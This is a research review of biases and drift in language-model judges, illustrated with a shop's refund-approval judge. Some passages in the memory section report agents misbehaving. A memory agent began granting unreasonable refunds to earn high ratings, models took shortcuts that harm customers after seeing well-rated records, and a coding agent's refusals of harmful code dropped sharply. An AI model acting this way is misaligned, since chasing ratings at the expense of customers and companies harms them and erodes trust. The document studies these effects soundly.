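Li and Ding recommend shuffling the items as usual, fitting the model to all the verdicts and comparing the groups' average θ. Standard statistical software can do this. In the simulation with equally good groups, the usual test on the fitted model gave false alarms 3.8% to 5.5% of the time. Resampling whole batches, which relies less on the model being right, had a false-alarm rate of 18% with 30 batches and 6% to 8% with more. When the simulated judge had a memory of three verdicts but the fitted model allowed for only one, the false-alarm rate with 150 batches was 5.5%, compared with 70.5% for plain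 averaging.

They also tried the method on a real comparison between two statistical techniques, each of which had produced a list of pairs of terms that seemed to belong together in statistics papers. The three judges decided, in 160 shuffled batches, whether each of the 30 pairs found by only one technique was meaningful. An earlier human evaluation had favoured the newer technique.

| Judge | Plain averaging | Fitted model |
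|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Newer technique better | Newer technique better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Newer technique better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older technique better | No clear difference |

The fitted model agrees better with the human evaluation, but that evaluation is a weak standard because it comes from the 2020 paper in which Li and others introduced the newer technique. Many verdicts were also unanimous, including Gemini's on 60% of the pairs. If a judge accepts a pair every time, the data show that θ is high but not how high, so the estimate depends partly on the analyst's assumption about which values are plausible.

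*Skewed Score* (2025) proposes a related family of statistical models for assessing automatic graders. They estimate separate effects for the grader, the item and the model that wrote the answer, and can show whether two graders disagree about particular items.

Another remedy changes the order of the items instead of the analysis. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out sequences for experiments that apply several treatments to the same subject one after another, where each treatment may affect the result of the next. An even number n of treatments needs n sequences, and an odd number needs 2n. For four items A to D, one such set is:

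| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Batch 1** | A | B | D | C |
| **Batch 2** | B | C | A | D |
| **Batch 3** | C | D | B | A |
| **Batch 4** | D | A | C | B |

Every item appears once in each position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) uses this kind of design for a trial with four treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, which is similar to a judge accepting or rejecting items.

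With random shuffles, an item may come first unusually often by chance. The Williams order prevents this with no extra work, but the benefit is small. Li and Ding simulated the search for the best of six items. With Claude's coefficients, the Williams order raised the success rate of plain averaging by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, for example from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18 batches. With Gemini's coefficients, where being first makes little difference, there was no gain. The benefit also shrinks as batches get larger, because most of the unevenness is in the first position. Balancing the order does not improve the comparison of groups. In the simulation with equally good groups, averaging still picked the more varied one 98.5% of the time with 150 batches.

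Both remedies need the same items to appear in many batches, but each request in a live refund queue appears only once. The shop could instead use them on a reference set to measure how much earlier verdicts affect its judge's decisions and how much strictness varies between batches. It would have to fit its own coefficients, since Li and Ding's come from a single task with research proposals. If the judge gave scores instead of approvals and denials, the shop would need a different version of Li and Ding's model, and they have not worked out the bias or the best order for that version.

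A request judged in its own prompt can't be affected by earlier verdicts, but it is always first. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more lenient towards the first request in a batch, while Gemini was, if anything, slightly stricter. If models treat a lone request like the first in a batch, which Li and Ding did not test, switching from batches to one request per prompt would raise Claude's approval rate and slightly lower Gemini's.

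## Past scores, past decisions and feedback carried into new cases

Even when every request has its own prompt, the shop's software can add records that show the judge earlier verdicts. An appeal may include a record of the first denial, a lookup tool may add three similar claims and how the shop decided them, or the software may keep notes on what worked last time. As these records change, the judge's verdicts can drift from one session to the next.

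### An earlier score for the same item

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seeing an earlier score for an answer affects the grade a judge gives it. Eight models graded 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, answer and criteria. A second added a note that the answer was a revision, and a third added that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier scores were random numbers below 4, because the study imitates a workflow in which only failing answers are reviewed again. The models were not told that the scores were random.

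Each model graded every answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. The table compares the full record with no record:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
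| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though barely so for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Chance could explain the rises in pass rate in the last two rows. Temperature made little difference, but the kind of task mattered more. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

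Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring, a term from psychology for estimates that move toward a number seen beforehand. The evidence that grades move toward the earlier score is mixed. On one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1's grade would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, each extra point in the earlier score raised the model's grade by about 0.27. The record of an earlier score may act partly as an anchor and partly as a hint that the answer has already failed once. The attempt number may also contribute, since it appeared only alongside a score.

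Two changes to the prompt did not reduce the record's effect on that summarisation task. The record lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when the model had to analyse each criterion before scoring, and by 0.46 when it was warned to disregard earlier scores. The warning raised grades both with and without the record, so the gap remained.

The warning worked better on a real task. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 441 cases from a system that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11% when it did. For the other 219 cases, the researchers supplied a wrong label, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was shown.

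The shop's judge will probably reject more appeals if its prompt includes the first denial than if it includes only the claim. Customers rarely appeal an approval, so this effect would lower the overall approval rate. A high earlier score might make a judge more lenient, but the experiment didn't include any scores above the pass mark. The shop can avoid this problem by leaving the first verdict out of the prompt.

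### Past decisions on similar cases

Showing the judge similar past cases is a natural way to make its verdicts consistent. Each past case has facts and a recorded decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Best Buy's return policy, and wrote borderline requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four trials.

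Each request had six near-copies with a few details changed, three that deserved approval under the policy and three that deserved denial. Before deciding the request, the model received one set of three as past cases. These were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or had no recorded decision. The request and the policy stayed the same.

One customer requested a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update had removed the co-operative mode advertised on the store page. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other cases to discretion. DeepSeek denied the request in all six trials when three similar cases that deserved denial were marked DENY, but approved it in all six trials when the same three cases were marked APPROVE.

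Across the 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the three recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 38.5 percentage points in one column and 44.9 in the other, an average of 41.7 (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). Yao and colleagues call this increase the label effect. It was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests. On the policies of six fictional organisations, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

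The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases included no decisions, DeepSeek approved 26.2 percentage points fewer requests alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points. Verdicts therefore moved toward the recorded decisions (assimilation) and away from the decisions that the facts supported (contrast).

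If the records are correct, the two effects partly cancel. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when given correct past approvals and 28.7% when given correct past denials, compared with 55.1% when given no past cases. Accurate records could therefore make a judge stricter on borderline requests.

The effects add up when the records are wrong. The approval rate was highest in the table, at 73.6%, after cases that deserved denial but were marked APPROVE, and lowest, at 5.6%, after mistaken denials. A wrongly approved claim in the archive can therefore raise later approvals more than a rightly approved one.

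### Why good past cases lower approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model may use the past cases to work out what the request lacks. If three earlier customers played for less than two hours and the new one played for three, the difference is easy to see. This can be a sensible way to read precedents. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases make any request beside them look weaker, regardless of what it lacks.

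The explanations make different predictions when past cases deserve approval under an unrelated rule. Discriminative inference predicts no effect, because such cases reveal nothing missing from the request, while a contrast bias predicts lower approval. The experiment did not test this cleanly.

The study included a check on whether the facts only correct the model's mistakes. Three people judged 40 of the requests and 20 of the past cases without seeing any recorded decisions. Their consensus matched the intended decision on all 20 past cases. If the facts only corrected mistakes, they should have lowered approval mainly on requests people would deny, but they lowered it by 24.6 points on the 19 requests people approved and by 23.3 points on the 20 they denied. The model therefore moved away from the human answer on some requests. The estimates are imprecise, since the interval for the difference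 between the two effects runs from −25 to +24 points. They also fit both explanations, because the model may be responding to something missing that the rules don't require.

### How much depends on similarity

A shop's lookup tool won't always find near-copies of a new request. In another run, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The label effect was 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 in the same run when DeepSeek saw the request's own near-copies. The facts still lowered approval by 22.3 points, compared with 29.0 with the request's own near-copies. Recorded decisions may therefore matter most when claims are repetitive and a large archive contains something very close to almost every new request.

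The label effect also appears on requests that the model otherwise judges consistently. For 45 of the 65 requests, Luna gave the same verdict in all six trials without past cases, yet the label effect on those 45 was 27.2 points. When DeepSeek judged requests outside the borderline selection, it saw only near-copies of a different request, and the label effect was 4.0 points, just short of statistical significance. No one has tested how near-copies of a clear request would affect DeepSeek's verdict on that request.

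Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the label effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Reasoning also lowered its approval rate when it saw no past cases from 54% to 25%, so some of the reduction may come from this lower baseline.

Yao and colleagues also tried putting earlier cases in the conversation instead of retrieving them. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then one of 32 borderline requests. Its approval rate for the borderline requests was 9.4 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the result is inconclusive because the interval (−26.8 to +5.4) includes zero. The direction fits the contrast suggested by Temkit's scores for verdicts within a conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier cases' facts from that of the decisions, because each earlier case came with the model's own verdict.

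### Checking stored decisions before use

The shop could have a model decide each retrieved case again, from its facts alone, and show the judge the new decision instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested this on a store of 468 cases under fictional policies, after flipping a quarter of the decisions at random. The checker was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5. In the full version, it decided each retrieved case in a separate call. In a cheaper version, it screened the three retrieved cases together, then made separate calls only for those it was unsure about or that closely matched the request.

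The planned measure was how far DeepSeek's verdicts moved toward the errors it was shown. With unchecked decisions, the verdicts moved 15.7 points. The four combinations of checker and version reduced this shift by 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal, and each reduction could be due to chance. One reason the reductions fell short is that this measure also counts the checker's own mistakes, which occur even when every stored decision is correct.

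An additional analysis, which Yao and colleagues had not planned, counted only movement in the direction of the flipped decisions:

| What the judge saw | Errors placed at random | Errors in the cases most likely to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | +18.3 points | +40.2 points |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Facts without decisions | +2.9 | +16.7 |
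| Decisions made again by a checker | −2.0 to +5.9 | +4.9 to +9.8 |

On this measure, checking removed most of the effect of wrong records. An instruction in the judge's prompt helped little when the errors were in the cases most likely to be retrieved. A majority vote over four verdicts did not help either, because the prompt contained the wrong decisions all four times.

Showing the model past cases can still help. On 44 requests where the rules gave a definite answer, DeepSeek was right 89% of the time without past cases, 96% with only their facts, and 95% to 97% with checked decisions. For requests like these, most of the benefit seems to come from the facts, so the shop could leave out the recorded decisions with little loss of accuracy.

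Checking past decisions for errors can't help when a correct decision misleads the judge about a new case. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem in models that run on a user's device. It proposes training a model on the decisions of a second model that is hardly affected by similar earlier cases.

### A feedback loop, as an illustration

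If the shop stores its judge's own verdicts and retrieves them later, the label effect could feed on itself. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose each month's approval rate rises in proportion to the share of retrieved cases marked APPROVE, and that the retrieved cases are a fair sample of last month's decisions. Then

aₜ = b + L × aₜ₋₁,

where aₜ is the approval rate in month t, L is the label effect written as a fraction, and b stands for everything else that affects approval.

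If an edit to the policy permanently raises b by 5 points and L = 0.42, the approval rate is 5 points higher in the first month, 7.1 in the second and 8.0 in the third, and it settles 8.6 points higher. The eventual increase is 5 × (1 + L + L² + …), or 5 / (1 − L), so the loop multiplies the original increase by about 1.7. With L = 0.09, the multiplier is about 1.1. The rate settles in both cases because each month adds less than the one before.

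A temporary push fades. If b returns to normal after one generous month and L = 0.42, the excess falls from 5 points to 2.1, then 0.9, then 0.4. It fades more slowly if the lookup tool draws equally on every decision the shop has made. The number of stored decisions would then have to grow tenfold before the excess fell to about a quarter of its original size.

The calculation assumes a straight line between the two extremes that Yao and colleagues compared, three APPROVE decisions and three DENY decisions. Their requests were mostly close calls for DeepSeek, and a typical queue contains many easier ones, which would lower L for the queue as a whole. But L could rise as the archive grows, because a larger archive is more likely to contain near-copies.

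The calculation also ignores the facts of the retrieved cases. If approvals rise because customers send stronger claims, the archive gains correct approvals. In DeepSeek's results, the difference between correct approvals and correct denials was 15.4 points (44.1 − 28.7), which gives a multiplier of only about 1.2. If approvals rise because the judge makes mistakes on the same kinds of claims, the facts do not change and L stays near 0.42. The loop would therefore amplify mistakes more than improvements in the claims.

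An average can also hide requests that behave differently. DeepSeek's verdict on the Steam refund depended entirely on the recorded decisions. Suppose it always follows the majority of three past decisions on claims like that one. If a share s of the stored decisions are approvals, at least two of the three retrieved will be approvals with probability 3s² − 2s³. Starting from 60%, the approval rate would rise to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90% in successive months and approach 100%. Starting from 40%, it would fall toward zero. The shop could end up approving nearly all claims of some kinds and denying nearly all claims of others while its overall approval rate barely changed.

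The shop can break the loop by retrieving only cases that its staff decided. Mistakes in those records would still affect the judge, but it would no longer use its own verdicts as precedents.

### Feedback on how decisions turned out

When a model sees the outcomes of its past choices, early results can also lead it to repeat a pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models acted as hiring consultants in a fictional town. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It chose one applicant and was immediately told whether the hire had succeeded. The model was not told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job.

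The models nevertheless began to reserve certain jobs for certain groups. Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes, such as one that included doctors and another that included janitors, and measured segregation with the index

2 − H,

where H is the average entropy, in bits, of each group's distribution over the four classes. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if every group works in only one class. Random hiring gives 0.25, because 40 hires never spread out perfectly. Human participants in the original experiment scored 0.84. The most advanced models from each family averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Within each family, newer and larger models segregated the groups more.

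This happened because the models stopped trying alternatives too soon. Once a Tufa has succeeded as a doctor, hiring another Tufa is a safe choice, and the model gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. The pairings of group and job mostly differed from run to run, so the models were probably not applying a stereotype from training. The evidence that stopping too soon was the cause is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without reasoning. It scored 1.79, but its pairings were the most consistent between runs, and it already showed a slight preference when given a single vacancy with no history.

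Segregation did not lower the models' expected success rate in this game, because any way of choosing would produce 36 successful hires in 40 on average. A model rewarded only for success therefore had no reason to explore. When the options differ, however, committing early can lead to worse results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents should do a task. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and often it was the worse one.

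Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models they tested. In a version of the experiment about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education reduced segregation more than adding hair colour and tattoo shape. Asking the models for fair decisions helped somewhat. The best remedy was a bonus of 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini segregated less than random hiring would. But if the groups really suit different jobs, the bonus lowers the success rate.

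All 40 rounds took place in one conversation, so the experiment does not show bias passing between sessions. It also could not show drift toward approval, because the model had to hire one of four applicants each time. A model judging refund claims could learn in the same one-sided way if its prompt included the outcomes of past claims. The shop may discover that an approved claim was fraudulent, but rarely that a denied one was honest. If a few early claims from one town go badly, the model might stop approving claims from there and never get the evidence that would correct it.

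### Judges with lasting memory

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes existing systems in which judges turn earlier evaluations into collections of known failures or templates for criticism, then use these on later cases. It also reports that tests of one such system found limited benefit from this memory and signs that errors could spread.

No published experiment seems to have measured how the approval rate of a judge with persistent memory changes over many sessions. The closest is in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent stored its past actions and the ratings that simulated customers gave it, and retrieved relevant records for each new customer. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test queries and counted how often it acted against the interests of the customer or the company.

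This unsafe rate stayed stable until round 60 and then rose suddenly. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. From the logs, that refund is a plausible cause of the rise, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. There were also only 10 test queries, so each one changes the rate by 10 percentage points. If the pattern is real, it differs from the smooth convergence in the feedback-loop calculation, because one well-rated mistake can change how the agent handles many later cases.

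In a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In each set, a shortcut that could harm someone's interests had earned good feedback. Seven models took an unsafe action in 72% of cases on average with these records in their prompts, and in none without them. Telling the models to use the records only for reference and to decide independently lowered the rate to 51%.

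Memory can affect decisions that have little to do with the stored experience. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from its work on ordinary software problems. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. They compared the agent before and after three rounds of learning, but did not follow it over months of use.

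Choosing which records to store can limit the damage. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds that agents tend to follow retrieved records, including wrong ones, and that adding and deleting records selectively improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points. Deleting a bad rule may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule can shape an agent's actions, which are then recorded and lead the agent to infer the rule again. If the shop's software stores a note that customers who mention a courier deserve refunds, the judge will approve more of those refunds. If someone then deletes the note, a later summary of the approvals could bring the rule back.

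Wang and colleagues compared ways of storing experience over ten rounds of learning, using three models and three sets of simulated tasks. Agents that kept only records of what happened succeeded on 53% of new tasks on average, and those that kept only the rules they had inferred succeeded on 49%. The best method, at 60%, kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task when it was useful, and then discarded the guidance. Mistakes in the records can still carry over into new tasks. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether this method would keep a judge's standard steady.

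## Asking the same questions for weeks or months

A judge that sees no earlier cases could still give different verdicts in October than in September, because the service behind it may have changed. To detect this, researchers have to send the same prompts to a live service for weeks and keep the answers. If the answers show a lasting change even though the requests specify a fixed model snapshot, the cause must lie in the surrounding service or in the researchers' own software. If the requests go to an alias or a consumer chatbot, the provider may have swapped the model.

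### Five chatbots over thirty days

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations judge the same 55 items twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces, where the provider chooses the model version, hidden instructions and tools, and can change them without notice.

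Forty of the items were actions of the last four US presidential administrations, which the chatbots scored from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The other 15 were hypothetical reforms, which they scored from 1 to 5 for the size of their benefit. Each chatbot received all the actions in one prompt and all the reforms in another, always in a fresh temporary chat. The second run of the day immediately followed the first. The order of the items changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. The runs produced 16,500 judgements.

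Vasilyev measured change by the average absolute difference between two scores for the same item. On the 11-point scale for actions, the results were:

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Added when the runs are one day apart | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Added between 1 and 25 days apart | 0.06 to 0.14 (Mistral about 0.3) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

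The difference jumped overnight for every chatbot. One more day of news can hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010, so Vasilyev attributes the jump to the new order of the items. How far an item had moved in the list had little effect, which suggests that the arrangement of the whole prompt mattered more than an item's own place in it. Xie and Alanwar similarly found that in their batches, the order of an item's neighbours flipped more verdicts than its slot did. In Vasilyev's study, however, the order and the date always changed together, so it can't fully separate their effects. Running one order on two days, and two orders on the same day, would have separated them. If the shop re-scores its reference set in batches, reshuffling the set each month would add flips unrelated to the month.

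The difference grew slowly after the first day. For every chatbot except Mistral, action scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, still less than the usual gap between two companies' chatbots on the same day. On the reforms, the difference grew less or not at all.

Vasilyev concludes that the judgements are robust, and for broad questions they are. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order, and two different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time. But the shop needs to know whether approvals went up or down. Neither an absolute difference nor a flip rate can show the direction, so the shop has to get it from the daily averages.

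### Three changes behind unchanged names

The daily averages contain three changes that Vasilyev could tie to events in the services.

Every day, Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff dates. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but from 18 to 24 September, except on the 22nd, it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were 16% longer, it rated the reforms lower, and it gave actions a score of zero about twice as often. On the 22nd, it answered January and its other answers were back to normal. The reported cutoff and the judgements changed together, so Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those six days, although a reported cutoff alone is poor evidence of which model is answering. It wasn't the next release, Sonnet 5.5, which reported June 2026 when it appeared.

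Mistral's chatbot changed permanently on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its interface. The only sign that day was a new name for the incognito mode, and the separate Think option disappeared the next day. The chatbot's comments on the actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its confidence in its action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The average distance of the action scores from zero fell from 3.20 points to 2.50. For five of the eight measures Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap with the range before it. Mistral does not say which model the new interface uses.

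Opus 5 behaved unusually on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. The share of actions it scored as zero, otherwise at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at the High setting and 14% at Max, and words such as "uncertain" appeared in about twice as many comments. Both settings changed together, so the cause was probably something they shared. Opus 5 returned to its usual answers on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and kept giving them for the rest of the month. Nobody outside the company knows why. The change was visible only in the judgements, because comment length and the reported knowledge date stayed the same.

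Testing whether five days are unusual proves little if they were picked from a month because they looked unusual. Vasilyev therefore compared all nine days before the release with the release day and all the days after it, even though four of the nine were ordinary. Eleven of twelve measures still differed significantly.

The reform scores show which way each change went:

| Chatbot | Days affected | Average reform score, ordinary days | Average reform score, affected days |
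|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 days, 18–24 September | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| Mistral | from 27 September | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Claude Opus 5, High | 5 days, 15–21 September | 3.80 | 3.47 |
| Claude Opus 5, Max | the same 5 days | 3.85 | 3.08 |

All the scores fell. If the shop approved anything that scored 4 or more, each of these changes would probably have reduced its approvals. The judges became more cautious rather than simply stricter. On the actions, Opus 5's scores moved toward zero for all four administrations, including the two with negative averages, so its harsh verdicts became milder as well. Caution lowers the scores of good cases and raises those of bad ones, and its effect on an approval rate depends on whether most cases lie above or below the cut-off.

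### How a single step can look like a slope

Mistral's curve rose steadily, from a difference of 0.67 points between runs one day apart to about 1.0 between runs 25 days apart. The daily averages show a single step in the middle of the month, with no trend before or after it that could explain the rise, even though the curve looks like the result of a small drift every day.

The slope comes from pooling. To get the point on the curve for a gap of d days, Vasilyev averaged over all pairs of days that far apart. In a 30-day study with a step after day 14, there are 30 − d such pairs. For gaps of up to 14 days, d of them have one day on each side of the step, so the share of pairs that straddle it is

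d / (30 − d).

From a gap of 16 days, every pair straddles it. Suppose, as an illustration, that scores differ by 0.65 points on average when both days are on the same side of the step and by 1.00 when they are on opposite sides:

| Days apart | Share of pairs that straddle the step | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 14 | 88% | 0.96 |
| 16 or more | 100% | 1.00 |

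The result is close to Mistral's real curve, from a judge that changed once.

Short episodes can also look like gradual drift. Opus 5's unusual days all fell in the first third of the month. An unusual day is compared with an ordinary one in 6 of the 29 pairs of days that are one day apart, and in 2 of the 5 pairs that are 25 days apart. Some of the slow growth in the Opus curves may therefore come from that one week. The Gemini Flash results are better evidence of real gradual drift because Vasilyev identified no change of service for that model, although its 25-day figure also rests on only five pairs of days.

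Vasilyev also plotted the scores by date, which reveals the step if all the data come from one account. Mistral moved its customers over in phases from 14 September, so a company that averaged the verdicts from hundreds of accounts would have seen a gradual decline even when plotting by date, although each account changed overnight.

A step change happens on a particular date, so the shop can look for a cause and treat the verdicts before and after it as coming from two different judges. Gradual drift has no such date, and any correction the shop makes soon becomes outdated.

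### A fixed snapshot for three months

The chatbots in Vasilyev's study could change at any time, but in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024, accessed through OpenAI's API. They asked it the same multiple-choice physics question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, always with the same instructions and at temperature 1. The 6,930 answers, each scored between 0 and 1, averaged 0.632.

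The average score showed no upward or downward trend over the three months (p = 0.303). This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a pinned model can stay stable, but it comes from a single physics problem, which the model had to solve rather than judge someone else's work. A pinned model could keep the same average score on that problem and still become more lenient about refunds.

Tschisgale and Wulff did report another kind of change, in regular cycles. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths, and found six waves stronger than chance would usually produce. The periods were 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculate that these waves together explain 20.3% of the variance in the three-hourly averages, and that the score could differ by 0.139 between the best and worst moments.

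None of the six waves has a period of exactly 24 hours, but a daily rhythm can produce waves with other periods. If the rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, a weekly wave multiplies the daily one, which produces two waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies. One cycle per day plus or minus one-seventh of a cycle per day gives periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits this well, and the 30.9-hour wave less well.

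The evidence for these cycles is weaker than the 20% figure makes it look. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies with a 5% false-alarm rate at each, so about four waves should pass even in pure noise. Four chance waves of the observed strength would account for about 14% of the variance.

The published figures also leave little variance for the cycles to explain. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if the time of day made no difference, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.26² / 10, or 0.0068. The combined power of the six waves was 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. Randomness between answers therefore accounts for nearly all the variance between time points. The total is an estimate with an error of about 5%, so there may be a real cycle, but it probably explains much less than a fifth of the variance.

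Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause. Demand for chatbots is higher in working hours and on weekdays, and a provider might keep response times short by sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model or by shortening the prompts. Either could make the answers worse. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure load and did not know what OpenAI did when its servers were busy. Thinking Machines Lab showed that load also affects how a server groups requests, which changes the rounding of the model's calculations. But that should alter individual answers at random, and there is no obvious reason for it to lower the average at particular hours.

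They propose testing whether server load causes the cycles by running an openly available model on a private machine, where other people's requests can't interfere, and comparing it with hosted models from several providers. If it does, the cycles should vanish on the private machine. Recording the response time of every query would also help, because slow answers are a rough sign of a busy server.

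Even without knowing whether its judge varies by hour or weekday, the shop could run both reference tests at the same hour on the same weekday. Otherwise, if the judge were more lenient at night, a test on a Monday morning in March and another on a Saturday night in June would appear to show drift when there was none. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the queries evenly over at least one full week, which costs more but also gives the average that customers experience.

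### When the version was free to change

Studies from 2023 made it widely known that models could change without announcement. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task, and GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Random variation was much too small to explain the fall in accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the 2023 researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly and found two notable changes, from March to April and from June to July, with stable results in April and May.

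In *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate 108 test answers in macroeconomics from one to five stars, eleven times over 14 weeks. They do not state whether the model version was fixed. The first ten rounds of ratings, from April to June, agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.999. The average of those ten agreed less well with the July round, at 0.944.

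These two numbers aren't directly comparable because the first describes an average of ten ratings and the second an average of two. Converted to agreement between single ratings, they become about 0.99 and 0.89, so the change in July was larger than it looks. GPT-4 rated individual answers differently, but there is no sign that it became more lenient overall. A version of the measure that penalises any change in the average rating gave the same 0.944 as a version that ignores it, so the average can hardly have changed. The July figures for content and style are identical, which may be a copying error.

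The other study points to a likely cause. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) used GPT-4 to score how well people had recalled a story. It ran the scoring through the alias `gpt-4` on 23 May and again on 3 July. Between those runs, OpenAI published a fixed snapshot dated 13 June. The July scores correlated at 0.99 with the snapshot's scores but only 0.92 with the May scores, so the alias had almost certainly moved to the new snapshot. The correlation with human scores rose by 0.05, so the unannounced change improved scoring on this task.

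The behaviour of a model reached through the same alias can still change over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Two measurements can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual, so a study needs measurements on many dates to find out when it took place.

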